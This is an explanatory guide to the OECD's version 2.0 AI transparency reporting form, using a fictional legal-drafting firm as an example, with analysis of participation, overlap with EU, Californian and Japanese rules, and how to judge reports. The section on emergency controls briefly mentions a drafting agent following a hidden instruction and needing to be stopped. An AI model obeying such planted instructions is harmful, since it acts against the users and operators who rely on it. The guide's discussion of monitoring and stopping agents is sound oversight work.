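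Halden runs one drafting agent and doesn't let customers connect others, so it should leave the box blank. That would change if a law firm's own agent could send requests to Halden's. Halden would then be dealing with an agent it had neither built nor tested, and would need to establish which person had authorised each request.

Question 15A also lists "Monitoring agent to agent interactions" among the kinds of information that an organisation publishes. The entry is odd because the rest of the list consists of things like test summaries and instructions for use. An organisation that does such monitoring should tick the entry only if its public documents describe it.

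### Emergency controls and telling users

Question 13, on monitoring after release, has a box for emergency controls on agents. The OECD's examples are interrupting a sequence of actions, overriding permission to use a tool, and withdrawing authority delegated to the agent. These overlap with interruption in 14A, but the two answers can describe controls used by different people. The lawyer's stop button ends one task, while Halden also needs a way to stop the agent for every customer at once, for instance after discovering a hidden instruction that the agent follows.

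Halden has a setting that cuts off the agent's access to case files everywhere. Halden should rehearse using this setting before ticking the box, ideally on a Sunday evening when the engineer who built it is away. It should also check what happens to half-finished drafts, since a lawyer with a Monday deadline needs to know which ones are incomplete.

Question 26, on informing users, has a box for telling people when a system acts autonomously or on their behalf. Modifying files is one of the OECD's examples, so the drafting agent qualifies. Halden's existing notice that answers come from AI is not enough for this box, because it doesn't tell users that the agent has changed anything. Halden could show each action as it happens and attach to every draft a list of the files the agent opened and the changes it made. The list would also help the lawyer check the work.

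Agents appear once more in 19A, where organisations can describe further transparency measures. Halden publishes its agent's permissions on the help page it already cites under question 15, so it can still answer "no" to question 19.

### What other organisations reported

On 1 December 2026, Russo and Choi published an analysis of the answers about AI agents in the first 31 reports under version 2.0. They found agents used in areas including customer service, healthcare, online marketplaces and legal research. Organisations' use ranged from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases.

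| What organisations reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | 84% |
| They have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| They cover agents in their risk management across the life cycle | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| They assess the whole system as well as the model | 8 of 26 | 31% |

The eight organisations in the last row assess the agent's tools, data and memory, any connected systems, and the work and setting in which people use it, as well as the model. Their methods include threat modelling for the whole system, architecture reviews and workflow analysis. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, so Halden isn't too small to do the same. Halden could reasonably start with its list of permissions and its whole-task tests.

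These counts come from voluntary self-reports that the OECD did not check. Some also required more interpretation than others. Question 2 has a tick box for agent-specific practices, so anyone can recount that figure from the published reports. To count the organisations that assess the whole system, the analysts had to read free text and decide what qualified. No question is directly about whole-system assessment, and the OECD requests details on agents in 7A only "where relevant". Eight organisations mentioned assessing the whole system, but some of the other 18 may do it without having said so. The 31% is also weak evidence about companies that never filed a report.

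### What practitioners told the OECD

Interviews offer more detail on how much freedom organisations give their agents. For the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), researchers interviewed practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy, according to Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (2026). This rules out little, since even one forbidden action is a restriction. Organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks whose results they could check and whose errors were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a fixed checkpoint, where a person had to review or approve its work.

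Park's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, lists payments and data deletion as typical actions that needed human approval. In customer support, agents drafted replies that employees corrected and sent. The OECD's researchers called this arrangement "human on the loop", a phrase that others reserve for a person who watches an agent and steps in only when needed. Because usage varies, a company filling in the form should name the actions that need approval instead of relying on such labels.

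The interviews have much the same weakness as the reports. The researchers contacted 74 organisations, and the 25 that agreed to take part, nine of them Japanese, were already studying or using agents. As Park notes, the researchers described the results as illustrative and as the organisations' own perspectives, without measured effects or independent evaluation. Anthropic, Fujitsu and NTT both gave interviews and filed reports under version 2.0, so some of the agreement between the two sources comes from the same companies giving the same account twice.

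The practitioners also named problems they had not solved: a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, attacks through hidden instructions, and unclear responsibility when several organisations are involved. The form has boxes that touch on the first two, but none of its agent items covers the third. If Halden's agent damages a client's case, the fault might lie with the model supplier, Halden's permissions or the lawyer who approved the draft. Halden can use 7A to explain how its contracts assign responsibility.

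## Reusing evidence prepared for the EU AI Act and other rules

Many organisations that fill in the form have already described their AI work to others, such as a regulator, an auditor or a large customer. How much of that material they can reuse depends mostly on which laws apply to them. A company that trains large models and offers them in the EU should already have the facts to answer several of the hardest questions. Halden has far less to reuse, and it prepared much of that material to comply with privacy law.

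The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and a company's duties under it depend on the company's role and the system's risk. The EU Code of Practice adds detail for providers of general-purpose models, in chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a provider can sign the code to help show that it complies with the Act, or can show compliance by other means. The safety chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

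### How far the questions overlap

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the code. It found that 80% of the form's questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that "58% of these" align strongly or partly. Two CeSIA staff members, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reported the result in *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an OECD blog article with a disclaimer that the opinions are theirs alone.

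If the 58% is a share of the 80%, about 46% of all questions align at least partly with the EU rules (0.80 × 0.58). Another 34% concern a subject that the EU rules cover but align weakly or not at all, and the remaining 20% fall outside the rules. The overlap would be larger if CeSIA meant 58% of all questions, but the word "these" suggests the lower figure.

Judging by its percentages, CeSIA probably counted the form's sub-questions as well as its 31 questions. No whole number of questions out of 31 rounds to 80%, since 25 would be 81%. With sub-questions included, the total is 74; 59 of 74 is 80%, and 34 of those 59 is 58%. However, another way of dividing up the form could give the same percentages.

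For most organisations, 46% is an upper limit, because CeSIA compared the form with the Act and the code together, and only a provider of the most capable models has to deal with nearly all of both. "Partly" may also mean that one sentence of an answer comes from a legal document and the company has to write the rest. Ségerie and Salter make the more careful claim that a signatory of the code can reuse much of the underlying evidence, though not necessarily the text.

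### From a legal file to a public answer

The AI Act is legally binding, whereas the OECD can only remove a company from a list. The European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated and order corrections. As a last resort, it can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as CeSIA explains in *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter in which it also campaigns for strict enforcement.

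The two sets of documents also have different readers. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models and has to protect trade secrets. The OECD publishes every answer unredacted. A passage written for the AI Office may describe a weakness or a supplier's system in more detail than the company can make public, and the company then has to rewrite it for the OECD. Regulators can also read the public version, so a company that describes its testing more favourably there than in its legal file risks being questioned about the difference.

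Documentation under the Act usually describes one model or system, while most of the OECD's questions cover the whole organisation. A developer that draws on a thorough file about its newest model should name that model in its answer, unless it tests its other models the same way.

The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* presents the voluntary approach as an advantage, because voluntary schemes can adapt faster than legally binding ones. It compares the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks, but banking regulators generally make those disclosures compulsory, so the comparison supports the case for compulsory reporting. The article's other example, the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, fits better. Even so, a network that ignores shared technical rules soon stops working with the others, and an AI company that doesn't report faces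 no comparable consequence.

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD said that aligning the form with several risk management systems would promote "interoperability". In practice, the same evidence can serve several purposes. But filing a report does not prove compliance with the AI Act, the code, or the Californian and Japanese laws discussed below.

### Three questions compared

**Copyright (question 9).** Signatories of the code's copyright chapter promise to keep a copyright policy, leave technical locks intact, avoid known piracy sites, respect machine-readable refusals such as those in robots.txt files, reduce infringing outputs and name a contact for rights holders. Questions 9A and 9B have boxes covering all of these, so a signatory that keeps its promises can answer the whole question from its copyright policy. It should first check that it also follows the policy outside the EU.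 The boxes on "transformative" preparation and "non-consumptive" use have no counterpart in the code, and a signatory can leave them blank.

**Governance (question 21).** Evidence prepared for Commitment 8 of the code answers this question only in part. The commitment requires a provider to allocate responsibility for systemic risks and describe the allocation in its safety framework. The European Commission's paper on this commitment includes a detailed checklist, which is also useful for drafting 21A. But the commitment covers only systemic risks, so a developer that screens job applicants with AI still has to explain who is accountable for that system. The code goes further than the form by requiring the provider to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could describe these resources in 21A, and readers would learn more from this than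 from an organisation chart.

**EU compliance files will not answer question 20, on usage statistics.** The EU rules do not require companies to publish figures on how different occupations, regions or sectors use AI, so a company will have these figures only if it collected them for other reasons.

The incident questions also partly overlap with EU requirements. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories with systemic-risk models must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. This material answers most of question 23 for serious incidents, but the question also covers less serious ones.

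### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against treating the regulation as a broad pause, and the dates support this.

| Date | What applies from then | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | No |
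| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 (a year later for models already on the market) | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to inform people about AI systems and AI-generated content | Only the duty on machine-readable marking |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems already on the market before August 2026, and a ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Yes: extra time for marking, and a new ban |
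| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for instance in recruitment, education and credit | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the bans, with the newest as the ninth. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the dates for the new ban and for stand-alone high-risk systems. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry association Leaseurope, gives the 2028 date.

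The postponement reduces what many firms can reuse today. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep risk management records and technical documentation that would help with questions 2, 7 and 15. A firm that sells recruitment software may not have written any of this yet, since its deadline is a year away. It could instead use its answers to the OECD's form as a first draft of the documents the law requires.

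Halden probably has no high-risk system under the Act. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret the law, but Halden sells its assistant to law firms. If a court bought it, Halden would have to prepare for the December 2027 deadline.

The marking duty is more urgent. Under Article 50(2) of the Act, providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, but an assistant that writes whole answers is unlikely to qualify. Halden had planned to tick only "manifest disclosure" in question 27, because it uses a visible notice and no hidden marks. If it sells in the EU, that answer, though accurate, may reveal a breach of the law to anyone who reads the report. Halden should take legal advice and fix the product before it files,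 and it should not tick "latent disclosure" until the fix is in place.

It can find the practical details in the Commission's code on marking AI-generated content. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act’s draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling* describes the second draft, from March 2026. Kennedys expects the code to become the main practical benchmark for these duties.

### What a small firm can reuse

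Halden can get some evidence from its model supplier. When a company that builds on their models requests technical documentation, signatories of the EU code must provide it within 14 days, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Halden should send its request at least two weeks before it starts on the form. It should also ask which parts it can publish, because the supplier may provide the documents in confidence.

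Privacy law is often the better source of evidence for a small firm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so a company that handles personal data in the EU should already have a contract with each supplier that processes data on its behalf. Halden's contract with its model supplier should cover what the supplier may do with lawyers' questions and when it must delete them, which is most of what Halden needs for 10A.

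| Existing material | Questions it helps with | What to change for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under the EU code | 1A, 2A, 21A | Add risks that are not systemic, and remove confidential details |
| Public summary of training data, which the Act requires from model providers | 18 | Add how the company sourced data labelling |
| Documentation from the model supplier | 2, 11E | Make clear which tests and controls are the supplier's |
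| Data protection impact assessment | 2, 10A | Replace client details with a general description |
| Data processing contract with a supplier | 10A, 11 | Summarise the duties without quoting confidential terms |
| Notices that tell users about AI | 26, 27 | State which products carry them |

Certificates and audit reports for the standards named in the form can save work on questions 5, 11 and 25. But all of these documents often record what a company intended to do when it wrote them, while the OECD's form is mostly about what the company does now. Before copying a sentence from a two-year-old impact assessment, Halden should ask the engineer who runs the system whether it is still true.

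### California and Japan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the OECD's form than the EU rules are, because developers must publish much of what it requires. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, the security of their model weights and their internal governance. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

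A company in this group can link to its Californian framework in 1A, 2A, 11E and 21A without confidentiality concerns, because it has already removed its trade secrets. It still needs to add material on everyday harms. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI tool that rejects qualified job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

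Japan relies much more on cooperation. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are to cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The Act has no fines and no regular filing that a company could reuse, but the government encourages voluntary reporting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a guide that explains the form's terms and collects common answers and good practices from the first round. For a Japanese company without customers in the EU or California, the OECD's report may be the most detailed public account of AI risk it is asked to write.

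| Framework | Who has to take part | Who sees the result | Main subject | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Nobody | Everyone | The organisation | Removal from the HAIP Brand |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of models on the EU market | Mainly the AI Office and business customers | Each model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers | Everyone, except for incident reports and some risk summaries | The company's framework and each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
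| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | No regular report | Cooperation with government policy | None |

### Is it the "only global framework"?

The OECD's press release of May 2026 called the form "the only global framework" in which companies report what they do to make AI safe and trustworthy. The next day's announcement on its AI website called it the "only international framework". The OECD (2025) had called it the "first" when version 1 launched. Unlike "first", "only" has to be checked against every scheme that has appeared since.

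The word "only" is literally wrong, because the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, run the AI Company Data Initiative, a voluntary survey in which companies around the world disclose how they govern AI. "Global" also overstates the framework's reach, since an organisation in Nigeria or Vietnam apparently cannot submit the form.

Other schemes are similar to the OECD's framework but don't compete with it directly. Companies from several continents signed the Seoul and New Delhi commitments, which the OECD cites in its form. Some of these commitments involve publishing information, but they have no common questionnaire, so each company uses its own format. The Singapore government's AI Verify framework has a standard list of checks, and it is stricter than the OECD's form in requiring companies to point to documentary evidence for these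 checks, such as red-teaming results. However, it is a national framework for testing a particular AI system, and companies share the reports with the people concerned instead of filing them in one public collection.

A narrower version of the OECD's statement is better supported. Among the schemes discussed here, only this framework has an intergovernmental body publish companies' full answers to a common questionnaire based on a code of conduct that several governments agreed on. A company that mentions this in its marketing should use the narrower wording.

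## Who has reported since the launch

By 30 November 2026, six months after the launch of version 2.0, the OECD had published 35 reports on the new form, compared with 25 in the whole first round. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none in the first round, so the number from other countries was unchanged at 25. Small firms probably make up a larger share of reporters than in 2025, but French firms account for most of that increase.

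### Counting the reports

The OECD keeps one public list for both versions of the form. On 30 November 2026 it had 60 entries. The list has no column for the version, but the dates separate the two rounds, with 25 entries from February to December 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026.

Anyone who repeats the count has to match some names by hand. For example, OpenAI appears as "OpenAI" in 2025 and "OpenAI Opco, LLC" in 2026. In a plain-text copy of the list, one American entry in each round has no name. The 2025 entry must be Google's, because Google is the only company in Bogen and colleagues' table of first-round reports that is otherwise missing from the list. The 2026 entry is very probably Google's too.

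| Country | First round (2025) | Version 2.0 (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Reporters came from nine countries in both rounds, with France and Luxembourg replacing Denmark and Israel. Reporters from G7 countries submitted 20 of the 25 reports in the first round (80%) and 30 of the 35 since the launch (86%), so the framework has become slightly narrower geographically. Italy and the United Kingdom, both G7 members, have had no reporter in either round.

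No reports have come from Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or Oceania. The eligibility rule explains only part of this, because companies from Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Australia and New Zealand, all OECD members, could have reported at any time since February 2025.

Version 2.0 has drawn 35 reports in six months, 75% more than the 20 that version 1 had after the same length of time. In both rounds, most organisations reported around the first deadline. In 2025, 19 of the 25 did so, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 31 of the 35 did so this time.

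### Who came back

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations have reported again: Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS.

The nine that have not reported again are ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. TELUS Digital belongs to TELUS, which did report again.

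Large firms were somewhat more likely to report again. Bogen and colleagues classed 18 of the 24 reporters they studied as large, three as medium-sized and three as micro enterprises. Infosys, which reported after they had finished counting, has hundreds of thousands of employees, so the first round had 19 large firms and six SMEs. Thirteen of the large firms and three of the SMEs reported again. One more SME reporting again would have nearly closed the gap, so this is weak evidence that small firms find yearly reporting harder to keep up.

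Coverage of the most capable models has changed little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, reported for the first time. Amazon reported in the first round but has not done so again. Meta has never reported. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report, because China neither adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI nor belongs to GPAI.

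### Who is new

Nineteen organisations have reported for the first time, bringing the total across both rounds to 44. Ten of the 19 are French. Canada has three (Cohere, OpenText and League), Japan and the United States have two each, and South Korea and Luxembourg have one each. The Luxembourg entry is Criteo, an online advertising company founded in Paris, so 11 of the 19 are arguably French in origin.

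The newcomers have widened the range of industries more than the range of countries. Telecoms groups, IT companies and AI developers dominated the first round. The new names include RATP, which runs the Paris metro; Excelya, which manages clinical trials for drug companies; Malt, which runs a marketplace for freelancers; Ubie, which makes a tool that helps patients check their symptoms; and Zaion, which sells voice assistants for call centres. Most of these companies are better known for what they do with AI than for training large models. The OECD hoped to attract such companies when it added the roles of application developer and deployer. The first answer in a company's report determines its role, whatever its industry.

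All four reports published in November came from newcomers: By My Side Labs in South Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France. None of them had pledged to report. Four is a small number, but the reports came from different countries and well after the launch publicity, which suggests that some organisations are now finding the form without a campaign.

### Pledges and published reports

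When the OECD launched version 2.0, it published a list of organisations that had pledged to complete a report. The alphabetical list has 56 entries. One is blank in a plain-text copy, but it falls between Fujitsu and H Company, so the missing name is almost certainly Google.

By 30 November, 21 of the 56 had a published report, or 38%. Experience made a large difference:

| Organisations that pledged | Pledged | Published by 30 November | Share |
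|---|---|---|---|
| Had reported in the first round | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| **All** | **56** | **21** | **38%** |

An organisation that has reported before can reuse much of its text and knows which departments to ask. A start-up that added its name to the list in May may have had only a rough idea of the work involved. The OECD most needs the 40 newcomers on the list if it wants to broaden participation, but three quarters of them have not yet published anything.

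The 35 organisations with an outstanding pledge include Amazon and SoftBank, which reported in 2025 but have not renewed. They also include the French language model developer Mistral AI, the IT services groups Capgemini and Sopra Steria, and the German online retailer Zalando, none of which has ever reported.

None of the 35 has broken a promise yet, because submission remains open and the pledge list sets no date for delivery. Some may have submitted reports that the OECD has not yet published, since it published none of the summer's reports until October. Still, the September deadline that the OECD announced with the pledges has passed. Anyone who cites "more than 50 organisations" as the framework's participation is counting pledges.

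Fourteen of the 35 published reports came from organisations that were not on the list. Five of these organisations had reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. The other nine were new, so almost half of the 19 newcomers that have reported had never said publicly that they would. The pledges were therefore a poor guide both to who would report and to who would not.

### Whether the share of small firms rose

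At the launch, the OECD's Yasushi Masaki said that the streamlined process "will in particular support small and medium enterprises", as reported by IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Six of the 25 first-round reporters (24%) were SMEs. The OECD's list does not give company sizes, so the SME share among organisations reporting since the launch has to be worked out separately.

The 16 returning organisations include three SMEs: Fayston, Data Privacy and AI, and MGOIT. For SMEs to make up more than 24% of all 35 reporters, there must be at least nine, so at least six of the 19 newcomers must have fewer than 250 employees.

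Five of the 19 newcomers are clearly large: Artefact, Cohere, Criteo, OpenText and RATP. Another four (Excelya, League, Malt and Ubie) are established companies whose size is harder to judge from outside. The other ten look like start-ups, small consultancies or specialised software firms: the four November reporters plus EuroAIGuard Conseil, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, OneTreck and Zaion.

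| | First round | Version 2.0 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 19 | 18 to 22 |
| SMEs | 6 | 13 to 17 |
| Share of SMEs | 24% | 37% to 49% |

The lower figure for SMEs assumes that all four uncertain companies are large, and the higher one that all four are SMEs. Both figures also assume that the ten apparent SMEs really are SMEs. Even if four of those ten and all the uncertain companies turned out to be large, the share would still be 26%, slightly above the first round's.

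The share of SMEs very probably rose, and their number may well have doubled, but most of the additional SMEs are French. Outside France, the number of SMEs rose from six among 25 reporters to between seven and nine among 25. A gain of one to three firms is too small to attribute to the new form with any confidence.

The micro enterprise that Russo and Choi quote on AI agents may have reported in the first round, since the 31 organisations whose reports they studied include two micro enterprises from that round, MGOIT and Data Privacy and AI.

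Counts of SMEs do not distinguish between consultancies that advise clients on AI rules and small companies that build AI products. A consultancy has a commercial reason to file a report, because the report advertises its expertise. Data Privacy and AI, which reported in the first round, is one such firm, and EuroAIGuard Conseil appears from its name to be another. A ten-person company that builds a product on someone else's model is closer to the businesses the OECD said it wanted to reach.

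### Why so many are French

France held the G7 presidency at the time of the launch, and its government had set out to get developers to report. This worked well, judging by the pledge list. The list does not give countries, but many of the organizations on it are French, including the atomic energy research body CEA, Safran.AI, H Company, Probabl, Qubit Pharmaceuticals, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Sopra Steria.

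Seven of the ten French reporters had pledged by the time of the launch, before the final form was public: Artefact, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, OneTreck, RATP and Zaion. Some may have seen a draft in the pilot, but most probably decided to report more because of an invitation than because of the layout of the questions. An easier form could still have helped them finish. The other three, Excelya, EuroAIGuard Conseil and Odysai, were not on the list of pledges and may have reported for other reasons.

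Similarly, Japan, where the Process began, had more first-round reporters than any other country. In both countries, the government treated the framework as its own project, and companies were willing to join. But holding the presidency is not enough by itself. Italy presided in 2024, and no Italian organisation has ever reported. Canada presided in 2025 and has gone from two reporters to four.

There are at least three other possible explanations for the growth:

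- **The new form.** Version 2.0 has a place for companies that build on or use other companies' models, and many of the newcomers are of that kind. If the form were the main cause, however, one would expect similar growth in countries without a recruitment drive. Japan went from nine reports to eight, and the United States stayed at seven, with SUHUL and Felaris Global in place of Amazon and West Lake.
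- **The EU AI Act.** European companies had to prepare for new legal duties in 2026 and could have reused the documents. But the Act applies in all 27 member states, and outside France the number of reports from the EU fell from four to three.
- **Time.** Version 1 had been in use for more than a year before the launch, so companies could read earlier reports and see how others had answered. This probably helped everywhere, but it cannot explain why France gained ten reporters and Italy none.

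French recruitment is the explanation that best fits the pattern. The new form may have made recruitment more effective, since a freelance marketplace or a metro operator would have been harder to persuade to answer version 1, which focused on developers. The two causes will be easier to separate when the French reports come up for renewal from mid-2027, after France's presidency has ended. If most of the ten report again without a campaign, they must benefit from reporting.

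### The OECD's analysis of the first 31 reports

On 23 November 2026, OECD staff members Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo published the first in a series of articles on the new reports. It covers who is reporting and how they manage risks, based on the summer's 31 reports. The companion article on AI agents uses the same reports. The views in both articles are their writers' and not necessarily the OECD's.

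The 31 reports exclude four of the 35 now on the list. Those four were added in November, and all came from newcomers that appear to be small. On the same assumptions as before, between 9 and 13 of the 31 reports come from SMEs, or 29% to 42%. The share of small firms depends on which set is counted, so it helps to specify the set when quoting a figure. The 31 also include a larger share of organisations that reported in the first round (16 of 31).

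The 31 reporting organisations include OpenAI, a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. OECD staff describe the reporters as organisations that develop and deploy "the most advanced AI systems", which fits OpenAI better than the other two. The OECD counts each report once when it states what share of organisations follow a practice, so MGOIT, which has fewer than ten employees, counts as much as Microsoft. These shares are useful to a small firm that wants to know what its peers do, but they are a poor guide to how many of the world's AI users a safeguard protects.

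Comparisons with the previous year need particular care. The OECD's 2025 study covered only 20 of the 25 first-round reports, although the November article gives the impression that it covered all of them. The other five, from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys, came later. Only 14 of the 31 organisations in the new study were also in the 2025 one.

With so much turnover, a percentage can change even if no company does anything differently. Suppose that 14 of the 20 organisations in the 2025 study (70%) reported some practice, including ten of the 14 organisations that appear in both studies. If the same ten report it again, and so do seven of the 17 organisations that weren't in the 2025 study, the share falls to 17 of 31, or 55%. Readers could mistake this for a decline in the practice, even though every returning organisation that had reported it did so again.

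Following the same organisations over time avoids this problem. Sixteen, including Hitachi and Infosys, have now reported under both versions, and anyone can compare their two reports. A difference may still come from the new form rather than a change at the company, because a tick-box can prompt an organisation to mention a practice it left out of its written answer in 2025. Written answers to similar questions, such as who approves a release, are a better basis for judging whether anything has changed.

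## Judging a published report

The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them, so each one is an organisation's own account of itself. If a company writes that outside experts attack its models before every release, customers, researchers and officials have to look elsewhere to find out whether that is true.

The claim still has some value as evidence, because the company has made it publicly, under its own name, and has attested that it is accurate to the best of its knowledge. An employee, customer or regulator who knows it is false can quote it against the company. For this reason, specific claims are better evidence than general ones. A company that invents a claim like "Two outside firms tested the March release for three weeks" risks being caught, whereas nobody can disprove "We take red teaming seriously". Admissions also deserve more trust than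 boasts, since few companies would make up a weakness.

### Signs of a weak report

Bogen and colleagues found most first-round answers high-level and hard to verify, even those that were more detailed than other companies' answers. Version 2.0 still includes many written answers, so its reports can have the same weaknesses.

One sign is a link in place of an answer. About a third of the first-round reports relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some links added detail to an answer, but others replaced it. In April 2025, Anthropic referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, instead of describing its risk management. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had issued version 2.1 about two weeks earlier, and it revised the policy six more times by July 2026. Anyone who follows the reference today will probably reach rules that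 did not exist when the company reported. Readers can at least see from the changelog that the text has changed, which they often can't do with an ordinary web page.

Most organisations also failed to separate measures in operation from measures they were planning or piloting. The verbs often help to tell them apart. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that red team assessments "may also be carried out periodically" and that important findings "can be fed back" into later updates. Neither phrase establishes that OpenAI had done these things. In the same report, OpenAI described its testing of GPT-4o in the past tense and gave the number of testers and the languages they spoke, so that passage deserves more weight.

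Companies described their red teaming and safety evaluations but gave few numbers, such as error rates or benchmark scores. OpenAI listed some of its metrics, including the frequency of flagged outputs and differences in performance between demographic groups, but gave no values for them in the answer. It reported using more than 100 outside testers, which is a measure of effort. Readers would learn more from the number of serious flaws the testers found and how many OpenAI fixed before the launch.

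Finally, many companies named a policy without explaining how it works. Bogen and colleagues noticed this most in answers about accountability and risk, which revealed little about how companies assign responsibility or put safeguards into practice. Readers can look for an example of the policy changing what the company did, such as a postponed release or a withdrawn feature, because without one they know only that the policy exists.

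Reports from telecoms operators and IT services firms had a related weakness. They methodically covered ethics committees, security protocols and legal reviews, but mostly described general risk management, with little on the risks of advanced AI. If an answer would make equal sense with "cloud storage" in place of "AI", it probably describes procedures the company built for something else.

### Why some large developers wrote so little

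Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny, and with enough staff to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail than others. Some developers of foundation models wrote at length about their institutions and procedures, but they relied on documents they had chosen to publish and were vague about how their policies work. Others gave short, uniform answers and referred readers elsewhere.

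The researchers think competition and exposure to regulators probably shaped these choices. A developer whose rivals and regulators read its report closely may prefer to keep its account in documents it controls. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the motives largely from the reports themselves.

Another, more innocent explanation is that large developers already publish long documents, partly to satisfy several disclosure schemes at once, and gain little from rewriting them for the OECD. Small firms have no such documents and have to answer in the form itself. Both explanations can be true of the same company. But size alone does not lead to short answers, since large companies that sell technology to other businesses wrote some of the most detailed and technical reports.

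How to interpret a thin report therefore depends on who filed it. A large developer may disclose more in the documents it links to, so the reader should open them before deciding that the company has disclosed little. If a firm publishes nothing else, the report may be the only information available.

### Questions to ask of any report

Bogen and colleagues listed seven questions that a good answer about risk might cover, and separately recommended that organisations disclose independent audits. They meant the list as guidance for companies, but readers can use it too. The table shows where the answers should appear in the OECD's version 2.0 form.

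| What to find out | Where to look | What the form does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisation ranks its risks | 1, 1A | How it sets priorities among risks that stay below its thresholds |
| Which harms it addresses, everyday as well as extreme | 1, 1A, 2 | A common list of harms, so an omission is easy to miss |
| Who can stop a release, and how urgent problems reach that person | 2A, 7A, 21A, 23A | Whether anyone has ever used the power |
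| When staff identify, record and approve risks, and who is responsible at each stage | 2A, 7, 7A | The role responsible for each stage in question 7 |
| Whether safety staff are independent of product teams and commercial pressure | No question | The whole subject |
| Whether the board oversees AI risk | 21, 21A | How often the board discusses the subject |
| Which measures go beyond legal requirements | No question | The whole subject |
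| Whether anyone independent has audited the answers | No question | The whole subject, though questions 2 and 2A cover outside tests of AI systems |

The written answer on release decisions, 2A, is the best place to start. It should name the person or body that decides, the evidence they see and the conditions for going ahead. It also matters what the company counts as a release. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. A company that starts its review just before the public launch could describe an impressive process in 2A and still have employees working with an unreviewed model for weeks.

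The next answer to read is 1A, on thresholds for severe risks, where the reader is looking for something the company would refuse to do. An answer that covers only weapons and cyberattacks doesn't help a customer who plans to screen job applicants, because it leaves out the harm most relevant to them. If the company trains very capable models, an official should worry when the answer covers only biased or inaccurate outputs and omits dangers like weapons and cyberattacks.

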